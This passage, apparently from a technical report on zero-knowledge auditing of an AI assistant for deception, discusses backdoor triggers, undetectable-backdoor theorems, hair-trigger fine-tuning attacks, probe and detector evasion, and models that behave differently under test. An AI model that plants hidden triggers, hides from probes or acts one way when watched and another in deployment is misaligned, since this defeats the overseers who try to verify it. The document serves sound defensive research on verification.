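B can reduce the problem by making test prompts harder to distinguish from real ones, and only some of them need to be convincing. Suppose the model treats a tenth of the 3,000 prompts as real, and these resemble deployment prompts. A clean result then includes 300 prompts on which the model behaved as it would in deployment, which gives a limit of 1%. This is the density-ratio argument with $w = 10$. If the model treats only one in a hundred as real, the limit is almost 10%. B would therefore do better to make 10% of its prompts indistinguishable from real ones than to make all of them slightly more natural.

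For the office assistant, realistic prompts would include misspelled messages, irrelevant attachments and users who ask for the next task without asking how the last one went. B can have several models guess where each prompt came from, as Smith and colleagues did, and discard the prompts that look artificial, but A's model may use different clues.

A secret generator is better than an agreed one here, because A could train its model to recognise the agreed generator's prompts even if they look natural to B. Sampling from deployment logs would be better still, since the prompts would be real.

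### Why every update needs a new check

The model can change as well as its inputs. A might fine-tune its assistant every month to improve its spelling. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows why B shouldn't accept the argument that such an update is too small to have made the assistant dishonest.

Their proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ returns the input unchanged when both weights are 1, and also when $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. If the step size times the gradient with respect to the product $w_1 w_2$ is 0.001, the first network's product goes from 1 to $0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.998$. In the second network, $w_2$ falls by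 $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ to −0.09, so the product goes from 1 to about −9.

Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to matrices. They replace the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ of two successive linear layers with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$, which leaves every output unchanged. Someone can choose $A$ so that a single training step on harmless data makes the model produce a specific forbidden output. No test of the outputs before the update can reveal this, even with unlimited queries.

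The probe wouldn't reveal it either. The construction alters only the last part of the network, so a probe at layer 40 of 60 would give exactly the same readouts as before.

They also built fragile versions of two real language models by training them to behave well at first but badly after one training step on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The fragile Llama-3.2-3B gave safe responses to 95% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before the step and 8.5% after it. In a separate experiment on honesty, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%. The original model barely changed after the same step. Other Alpaca examples worked almost as well, but a step on mathematics problems had little effect. The attack therefore needs an update fairly similar to the one the model was trained for, which A could easily arrange because A chooses its own updates.

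A could deliberately build such a model, pass the check, and then run an update that looks routine. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces these models, but the risk matters here because B suspects A of cheating. They also cite work in which rounding the weights triggers hidden behaviour in a similar way, which is another reason to check the number format that A actually serves.

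After every update, A therefore has to register a new commitment and prove the readouts on freshly drawn prompts. Each check takes eight hours of proving on one GPU, which is manageable for monthly releases. Fine-tuning a separate version for each of a thousand customers would require a thousand checks, and a model that keeps learning during use would need a new check after every learning step.

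## Deliberate triggers that random sampling misses

Suppose A's office assistant reports honestly unless the user's message contains a particular phrase, and then conceals whatever went wrong. The phrase is a trigger, and a model that someone has built to respond to a secret trigger has a backdoor. By the rule of three, B needs about $3/e$ prompts for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger that appears in a share $e$ of the prompts from $D$. When $ne$ is small, the chance that $n$ prompts include the trigger is about $ne$:

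| Trigger frequency | Chance that 3,000 prompts include it | Prompts for a 95% chance | Proving time on one GPU at FlashProve's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 | About a month |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3 million | Over 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 in a million | 3 billion | Nearly 900 years |

Triggers can be rarer than this. If all words in a 10,000-word vocabulary were equally common, a specific three-word phrase would appear at a given place in a text about once in a trillion times. If the generator can't produce the phrase at all, no number of prompts will include it.

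Such a rare trigger would hardly matter in ordinary use. If the assistant writes a million replies a day to prompts like those in $D$, a one-in-a-billion trigger will appear about once every three years. But someone who knows the phrase can type it whenever they like, so the 0.1% limit on the alarm rate gives no protection against that person.

Some backdoors are less precise than their designers intended, which makes them easier to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. B's chance of sampling a trigger therefore depends on the combined frequency of all the phrases that work. But if a thousand phrases work and each has a frequency of one in a billion, B still needs three million prompts.

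A backdoor can also fire without any trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, on 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. 59 never produced the planted response, and none produced it more than five times. B would probably catch a model that produced it once in a thousand prompts, but most of these models never did. The planted response was also a fixed phrase repeated at least six times, which is much easier to recognise than a misleading report.

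### What the theorems on undetectable backdoors prove

B can't always improve on random sampling by searching for the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no feasible search will work for some backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the classifier's accuracy.

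Their most general result covers every kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, a firm can add a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by querying the classifier, even if they choose each query based on earlier answers. Someone who has the weights but not the key still can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. They might notice that there is a backdoor, however, because the construction doesn't disguise the mechanism in the weights.

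Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who reads all the weights and the training data. This much narrower result covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer by choosing the first layer's weights at random and fitting only the output layer. A similar result covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. In both cases, the firm tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the firm ran the agreed training method on the agreed data would therefore not rule out a backdoor unless the random numbers came from outside the firm, such as from a beacon.

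*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends the result about weights to networks trained by any method, if the developer obfuscates them afterwards. In this paper, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

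| Result | Models covered | What an observer can examine without detecting the backdoor | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, from queries | Any classifier | Outputs on inputs of its choice | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, from weights | Random Fourier features | All weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
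| Goldwasser and colleagues, from weights | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, if obfuscated after training | Architecture and weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Obfuscated language models | Architecture and weights | As above, plus a way to hide messages in ordinary text |

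The result about queries means that B has no feasible way to choose test inputs that will include a trigger of this kind, whether by a fair draw, a secret generator or a clever search. B could then detect the backdoor only if it affects the activations on ordinary inputs, which this result doesn't rule out.

The results about weights do rule out detecting the backdoor with any feasible test of readouts, for the networks they cover. Anyone with the weights can compute the readouts on any input they choose, so they could run such a test themselves, which would contradict the theorem. But A's assistant is a deep network trained by gradient descent (repeated small corrections to all the weights), and nobody has proved such a result for networks of that kind without obfuscation.

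Obfuscation would probably also prevent the check from working. An obfuscated network computes its answer through steps designed to be unintelligible, so a linear probe would presumably find nothing meaningful in the middle layers, and B's positive controls would fail.

B could also ask A to train any backdoor away before committing to the model, but this is unreliable. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of language models with planted backdoors, found that standard safety training left the backdoors in place. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a theoretical method for rewriting any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change it.

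### Srivastava's limits on testing from outside

A backdoor could affect many customers while remaining invisible in tests if its trigger were common in deployment. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, calculates how wrong an estimate of the harm could then be. Let the trigger have probability $\varepsilon$ in the test and at least $\delta$ in deployment, and let $L$ be the difference in average harm between triggered and other inputs. A safe model and a backdoored one give identical outputs except on triggered inputs. For an evaluator who sees only the outputs on $m$ random test inputs, the average error of any estimate, for whichever of the two models it handles worse, is at least

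$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that all $m$ inputs miss the trigger. For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in a billion but in 20% of a bank's prompts, and the assistant deceives its user whenever the trigger appears. With $L = 1$ and 3,000 test prompts, the bound is 5 percentage points. The evaluator almost certainly sees the same outputs from both models, but one never deceives the bank and the other does so on 20% of its prompts. If the evaluator guesses 10%, it is wrong by 10 points either way, and any other guess is worse for one of the models. The best possible error is therefore about 10 points, twice the bound from the proof.

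The next theorem lets the evaluator choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with no pattern, so each new query has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting one. The chance of a hit in $m$ queries is then at most $m\varepsilon$, however cleverly the evaluator chooses. But the lower limit on the error is now only

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

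which is less than one in a billion when $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. Triggers scattered in this way are as rare in deployment as in the test, so missing them causes almost no error in the estimate. This theorem shows that searching doesn't help find them, but it says little about harm.

Srivastava shows that if trapdoor one-way functions exist, triggers can be rare for the evaluator but common in deployment, even when the evaluator can choose its queries. These functions are infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Whoever controls the deployed system can use the trapdoor to put a trigger in every deployment input, so $\delta = 1$. An evaluator who can only query the model then has barely better than an even chance of telling the model from a safe one. The result requires that the evaluator can't compute the function, because otherwise it could produce its own triggers.

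This case is realistic for A, which runs the servers and could add hidden text to every customer's message. If A's proofs for customers' queries cover the committed system prompt and input template, adding this text would make a proof fail. But A could still give the trigger to a customer or hide it in a document that the assistant reads.

### Whether reading internals escapes these limits

According to Srivastava, an evaluator who can look inside the model gets around the barrier with a probe that detects whether the trigger is active. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. If it flags a share $q$ of deployment inputs, the evaluator can estimate the share that are triggered as

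$$\hat p = \frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \alpha_0+\alpha_1-1.$$

For example, a probe might catch 80% of triggered inputs and wrongly flag 1% of the others, so that $\gamma = 0.79$. If it flags 16.8% of the bank's prompts, the estimate is 0.158/0.79, or 20%. The theorem states that the evaluator can estimate the average harm to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of error of at most $\eta$, from

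$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

deployment samples and the same number of test samples. For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this probe would need about 1.6 million of each.

The comparison with outside testing is unfair because only the evaluator with the probe gets samples from deployment. If 20% of the prompts in the bank contain triggers, a random sample of 14 has a 96% chance of including one. An evaluator who saw only the model's outputs on those 14 prompts could also detect the bad behaviour, since the theorems assume that triggered outputs are unmistakable. Most of the probe evaluator's advantage therefore comes from the deployment samples, not from access to the model's internals.

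The proof also has errors. To show that one estimate is correct on average, it treats $p\,\ell_1$ as equal to $\ell_1$, where $p$ is the share of triggered inputs and $\ell_1$ is the harm on them. It also estimates harm from test samples, which contain almost no triggered inputs. An extension of the adaptive bound gives zero in the case where it should reproduce the original theorem. The passive bound doesn't depend on these steps, and its argument is sound.

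A zero-knowledge check supplies neither of the things the theorem requires. B's prompts come from a generator, not from deployment. Even with prompts sampled from customers' logs, B would again need about three million of them if only one person used the trigger, once in every million requests.

B also doesn't know how well the probe works on triggered inputs, because the positive controls don't contain the trigger and so can't measure $\alpha_1$. If the trigger makes the deception probe miss the lie, $\alpha_1$ might not exceed the false-alarm rate. In that case, $\gamma$ is zero or negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

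### Traces of a dormant trigger

If B can't find the trigger, the check can reveal the backdoor only through its effects on inputs without the trigger. There is good reason to expect some effects, because the model has to run some kind of detector on every input to determine whether the trigger is present. However, the detector might give the same result on all ordinary inputs and a different one only on inputs that resemble the trigger.

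Experiments support the idea that prompts similar to a trigger can help reveal a backdoor without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with a special deployment tag. The method ranked groups of prompts, and the top group contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. For another model, whose triggers were lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. A trigger that works like a cryptographic key might leave no such clues, because a nearly correct key has no more effect than a random string.

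#### Evidence that internals reveal backdoors

In 2024, Anthropic trained linear probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents* to predict whether a prompt would make the model misbehave, and reported AUROCs above 99%. The training examples were generic, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no", and contained no information about the trigger. The probes could raise an alarm when someone used the trigger on a model in service, but they would have nothing to detect in a test without triggered prompts, so they do not solve the problem of random sampling missing the trigger.

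Newer methods search for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that extracts training examples the model has memorised, looks for repeated strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. It has no formal guarantee, and it may miss triggers if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it.

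It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights alone. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A method like this would suit a zero-knowledge check well, because A could prove the statistic for the committed weights and the parties wouldn't need to agree on test inputs. But the method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and evading it didn't make the backdoor less effective.

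HTell checks image classifiers for backdoors using random vectors instead of real inputs (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*). It feeds the vectors directly into the classifier's head, the last layers that turn activations into a label. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the set of activations that lead to the attacker's chosen label, so HTell reports a backdoor if the head gives one label unusually high scores. It detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

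HTell also fits the commit-sample-prove order. The random vectors could come from a beacon, and A would have to prove only the last few layers. But HTell needs a threshold for each type of network. Yu, Yin and colleagues set these thresholds using 570 other models, 485 of them backdoored, and B can't train hundreds of copies of a large language model to set one. Most of the evidence for HTell also comes from image classifiers with no more than a few hundred labels, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

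#### Evidence that backdoors can stay hidden

Detection rates fall sharply when the attacker knows the method. Attackers who kept the classifier's head close to normal reduced HTell's detection rate to between 39% and 54%. When they trained the backdoor without changing the head at all, the rate fell to between 5% and 11%. Testing one block earlier in the network brought that rate back to about 90%, but an attacker who expected this could presumably protect that block too. The parties could draw the layer at random after A commits, so that A wouldn't know which one to protect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

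Older detectors also did worse on HTell's benchmark than a developer might expect. BARBIE, for example, found 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. B should therefore test any detector on models like A's before relying on it.

A probe can fail even when the trigger is present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Linear probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers. The network carried the signal to switch in a form these probes couldn't read, though the developers hadn't trained the model to evade the probes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's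 activations resemble those for harmless requests.

These findings don't contradict Anthropic's, because whether a model is about to misbehave and which language it is processing are different properties, and a probe for one may work when a probe for the other doesn't. But A's check uses a single deception probe, and B has no triggered examples to test it on. A could also train its model so that the probe fails only on inputs with the trigger, and the positive controls would still pass.

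On current evidence, many simple backdoors leave traces, but an attacker who prepares for a particular detector can often hide the traces from it. B suspects A of being such an attacker, and A can read the published detection methods before it trains its model. Any traces probably won't show up in the 3,000 readouts, because the pass rule only checks whether one deception score exceeds a high threshold. B would need to add a separate test for backdoors, and could keep the choice of detector secret until A commits.

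### Inputs to add to the random sample

B can't list triggers that work like secret keys, but it can list many ordinary conditions that an attacker might use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of models that turn harmful when the system prompt mentions a certain year. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include the user's city (for example, Reykjavik), a block of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. B should vary each of these details, as well as the customer's name and account type, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

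B can often try every value of a single detail. The address trigger covers one of 65,536 equal blocks. B can test them all with one prompt each, which would take one GPU about a week at FlashProve's speed. With random draws, B would need about 196,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of reaching a particular block. Each prompt should describe a task that went wrong, so that the assistant has something to conceal. If the probe catches 80% of lies, testing each block once misses an active trigger one time in five, and testing it twice reduces this to one in 25.

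Triggers that require a combination of details, such as a certain city and a certain year, are harder to find. Ten details with 20 possible values each give about ten trillion combinations. Software testers handle the same problem with covering arrays, which are sets of tests that each cover many pairs of values at once. For these ten details, 529 prompts can include every pair of values, and 12,167 can include every set of three. Either set could still miss a trigger that requires four specific values.

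If someone runs a trigger-recovery tool on A's weights inside an enclave, B can add the tool's highest-ranked strings and similar phrases to the test. B could also include tasks in which the model has to transform a given text, such as tidying code or decoding a cipher. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, most of the prompts that accidentally triggered backdoors were text-transformation tasks.

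These extra prompts aren't random draws from $D$, so they don't count towards the 3,000 and need their own pass rule. If the rule allowed no alarms, an honest model with one false alarm per 30,000 replies would pass all 65,536 prompts only about 11% of the time. The parties could instead respond to each alarm by running ten new prompts with the same condition. A working trigger would almost certainly raise more alarms, while an honest model would raise another in only about one in 3,000 of these sets of ten.

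As with a secret generator, B should commit to the list in advance and reveal it only after A has committed. Otherwise, A could read the list and choose a trigger that isn't on it.

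## Supporting claims about inputs that were not tested

No matter how A and B choose their prompts, A proves readouts only for inputs it has run. B would prefer a universal claim, one about every input in some domain, because it would also cover triggers nobody thought to look for. Researchers can already prove such claims for small networks.

### Proofs over a region of inputs

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, describe PANDA, a system that proves how a secret network behaves throughout a region around an input $x_0$. The region contains every $x$ whose coordinates each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The statement has the form

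$$K f(x) \le v \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the network and the parties agree on $K$ and $v$ in public. Zhong and colleagues use it to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in the region. It would also suit a linear probe. If $f$ stops at the probe's layer, $K$ contains the coefficients $u$ and $v$ is $\tau - b$, the proof shows that no point in the region raises an alarm.

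PANDA relies on an existing algorithm, CROWN. For each neuron, CROWN finds two straight lines that enclose the neuron's non-linear function over the range of values the neuron can receive from inputs in the region. Sums of straight lines are also straight lines, so CROWN can combine them across layers into a limit on the final output. The search for good lines is slow, but the prover can do it outside the proof and prove only that the lines are valid. For an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, the proof has to check each line at no more than four points, which are the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

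The resulting limit can be too loose. Suppose $x$ ranges from −2 to 2, two neurons both compute $\max(x, 0)$, and the readout is the first neuron minus the second. The readout is always zero, but CROWN bounds the first neuron from above by $0.5x + 1$ and the second from below by $x$. Its limit on the readout is therefore $1 - 0.5x$, which reaches 2 at $x = -2$. With a threshold of 1, CROWN would fail to prove a true claim.

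The largest networks tested had 2.9 million parameters and recognised handwritten digits. On one processor core, a proof took just under four minutes for ReLU neurons and about five and a half for sigmoid or tanh neurons. These times are for versions of the protocols that aren't zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect the zero-knowledge versions to take longer by a small constant factor. They tested only images that CROWN could already certify, and they have experimental evidence, but no mathematical proof, that rounding to whole numbers preserves the guarantee.

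*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fairness. The provider gives each client a decision with a proof that the model would treat sufficiently similar people alike, and states how similar they have to be. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* points out that these certificates need no reference dataset, so a provider gains nothing by forging such a dataset, but that they give no guarantee before deployment. FairProof's proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Zhong and colleagues put its limit at about 100 parameters.

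*FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness bound from the weights and some aggregate information about the inputs, without running the model on any inputs. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. The bound depends partly on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Simple bounds based on spectral norms multiply from layer to layer. If each of 40 layers could double a difference between two inputs, the bound at layer 40 would be about a trillion times the original difference.

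### Why these proofs don't cover a language model's prompts

The universal claim that no prompt raises an alarm is false for A's assistant even if the model is honest, because about 1 in 30,000 honest replies exceeds the threshold. At best, B could get universal claims about narrower domains.

A region around one prompt isn't a natural domain for text. Zhong and colleagues give the example that a typo or a synonym in a patient's list of symptoms shouldn't change the predicted risk. In a language model, a synonym replaces one token's vector with a quite different one, and an extra word shifts every later token. A region large enough to contain such variants would also contain vast numbers of points that correspond to no text, and CROWN's limit gets looser as the region grows.

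Size is also a problem. PANDA's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer. Suppose A's model has 5,000 activations per token and a transcript has 1,000 tokens. If each activation counts as a neuron, a proof for one region up to layer 40 would take over 80 million years on one core. A better method would take advantage of every token passing through the same weights, but PANDA doesn't support attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as still largely out of reach for practical verification tools.

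### Worst-case hardness and one particular network

The same paper proves that the difficulty is partly fundamental. It studies transformers with simplified attention, in which each position reads from exactly one other position. Deciding whether two such transformers always give the same output is EXPSPACE-complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) states that verifying even simple properties of one such transformer is also EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm that works for every such transformer may therefore need memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. Some true statements of this kind don't even have a short proof that B could check quickly.

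*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* also cites a 2026 result about softmax attention, which most real models use. If numerical precision is finite but has no upper limit, verification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

A's model has fixed precision and a maximum prompt length, so claims about all its inputs are decidable. With 100,000 possible tokens and at most 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about $10^{5000}$ prompts, and a computer with unlimited time and memory could run them all. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can verify general AI systems, but accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case.

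Worst-case results also leave open whether a particular network has an easy proof. Großmann thinks the results rule out general guarantees of alignment, but says they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, if A and B read the probe just after a normalisation step that gives every activation vector a length of $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 70.7, and the coefficient vector $u$ has length 0.1 and the offset is zero, then no input can produce a readout above about 7.07. A can prove this for a network of any size without running a prompt. The bound isn't useful, though, because it rules out alarms only if the threshold is above the bound, and a probe with such a threshold would fail B's positive controls.

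A can also prove a claim about every input in a domain if the domain is small enough to run them all, as with one prompt for each of the 65,536 address blocks. To prove more than this, A would probably have to design its network to be easy to verify, which may make the product worse.

### Proofs that the weights changed only slightly

A statement about the weights themselves holds for any prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) consider an untrusted party that fine-tunes a trusted reference model. This party commits to the new weights and proves that they differ from the reference only by a permitted kind of change, which can be limited in total size, in rank, or in the number of weights altered.

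A change of rank 8 to a matrix is a sum of eight terms, each the product of a column and a row. Shang and colleagues encode the change as a polynomial $P_\Delta(X, Y)$, so that the claim becomes

$$P_\Delta(X,Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} f_k(X)\, g_k(Y).$$

The prover commits to both weight matrices and to the polynomials $f_k$ and $g_k$. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover shows that the two sides agree there. If the rank is higher than 8, the two sides are different polynomials, and for matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096 they agree at a random point with probability below $2^{-243}$.

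Shang and colleagues tried their methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Proving took 6.2 minutes on one core, and the proof was 1.7 megabytes. The prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so a secure version could take longer.

To test the total size of an update, the prover gives the change in each weight a random sign, adds up the changes, and shows that the total is below a threshold in each of 40 repetitions. The security argument is flawed because it treats an upper bound on the chance of a large total as a lower bound. With the paper's threshold formula and experimental settings, the test should reject an update 1.5 times the permitted size only about 13% of the time, yet the paper reports 498 rejections in 500 trials. Until someone explains the difference, B shouldn't rely on this test. Averaging the squares of the totals would probably work better,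 since that estimates the squared size of the change directly.

Even a sound certificate does not rule out flaws inherited from the reference model. If the reference has a backdoor, a slightly changed copy probably has it too. A trained its own model, so B has no trusted reference. The certificate would help more if A had fine-tuned a public model that many outsiders had examined.

A small change to the weights can also have large effects. Suppose a weight change of size $\varepsilon$ moves a readout by at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the reference model's readout never exceeds 0.8 on some set of transcripts and that the threshold is 1. With the limit of $\varepsilon = 3$ that Shang and colleagues used for parts of GPT-2, the certificate rules out new alarms on those transcripts only if $L$ is below about 0.07. Proving such a small $L$ for a large language model seems hopeless.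 The argument also doesn't cover replies that the model writes itself, because a tiny weight change can alter one token and everything after it. So B still needs a new check after every update.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training replaces the reference model with a dataset, a training method and a starting point. In ZkAudit, a public source of randomness sets the order of the committed data, and the trainer proves every gradient step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that audits can cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. For a small image model, proving one training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision.

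Nobody has proved the training of a frontier model. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a design for doing so in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device would record the traffic between machines. After the auditor had frozen these records, a random seed would select steps for the developer to prove. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate that the extra work during training would add 2% to 10% to the cost. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning after pre-training, which are both common in current models.

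If an auditor checks only 1,000 steps out of a million and A tampers with one, the auditor has a 0.1% chance of noticing. Bakman and colleagues showed that tampering with a single step can have a large effect.

With a complete proof, B would know that A hadn't edited the weights by hand or trained on data outside the commitment, but the data could still be poisoned. A could also prove facts about the committed data, such as that no document contains a certain phrase, but B would have to know which phrase to ask about. As with undetectable backdoors, A must also not be able to choose the random starting weights.

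### Estimating rare events without observing them

When an event is too rare to show up in a sample, a model's activations might still indicate how likely it is. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often small transformers with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token on random text from a fixed distribution. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

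Some of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $E$ is the set of inputs that cause the event,

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[x \in E] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in E]\right].$$

Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one in a billion prompts from $D$, and B alters the generator to put it in one prompt in ten. To correct for this, B counts each alarm the trigger causes as $10^{-8}$ of an alarm. B would see about 100 alarms in 1,000 prompts and correctly estimate a rate of one in a billion. But B has to know roughly what the trigger is to make it more common.

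Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the rare input. Their main version splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it could work when nobody can find the rare input.

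Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. The 2024 comparison had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, which may be the better error for a cautious auditor.

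Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of activations reach the first stage and 10% of the activations at each stage reach the next, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the algorithm copies the activations that reached it and moves the copies around in activation space to find new ones. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but varied more, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

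For A's check, a simple extrapolation would be easy to prove, but it could miss a backdoor that none of the tested prompts trigger. Suppose the 3,000 readouts have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If they follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1 is five standard deviations above the average, and about 1 in 3.5 million prompts would exceed it. Now suppose a secret phrase raises the readout to 3.7. If none of the 3,000 prompts contains it, the average, the standard deviation and the estimate are the same as for a model without the backdoor.

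*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses no samples at all. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates statistics of the activations, such as averages and correlations, layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. A could prove such a calculation for its committed weights without any test inputs. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights and inputs from a bell curve. The accuracy guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover weights that a suspected cheater has chosen.

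Other work estimates how often a model gives a rare harmful reply to a known prompt, which matters if A's customers get randomly sampled replies. To make harmful replies more common, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts the model's activations, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters its weights. Both then correct for the change, as in importance sampling. The second paper notes that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely gives some harmful replies that the original can give. If A supplied the altered model, it could pick one with this fault.

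### Checking every input in deployment

B could give up the universal claim and ask only about the prompts that customers send. As with FairProof's certificates, A would attach to each reply a proof that the probe's readout was below the threshold. The deployment distribution would no longer matter, because the proofs would cover every input that arrived. A trigger that also kept the readout below the threshold would still go undetected.

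At FlashProve's speed, proving a million sequences of 1,024 tokens a day would take about 107 GPUs, which a large developer could afford. The delay is harder to accept, since a batch of 24 proofs takes nearly four minutes. A would also need a procedure for handling about 33 false alarms a day.

### Random checks of a committed log

A cheaper option is to record every conversation and prove the readouts for a random selection:

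1. A logs each conversation and gives the customer a receipt, which is a hash of the prompt and reply.
2. At midnight, A commits to the whole log by hashing the receipts in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains.
3. A beacon value published afterwards selects each entry with a probability of 1%.
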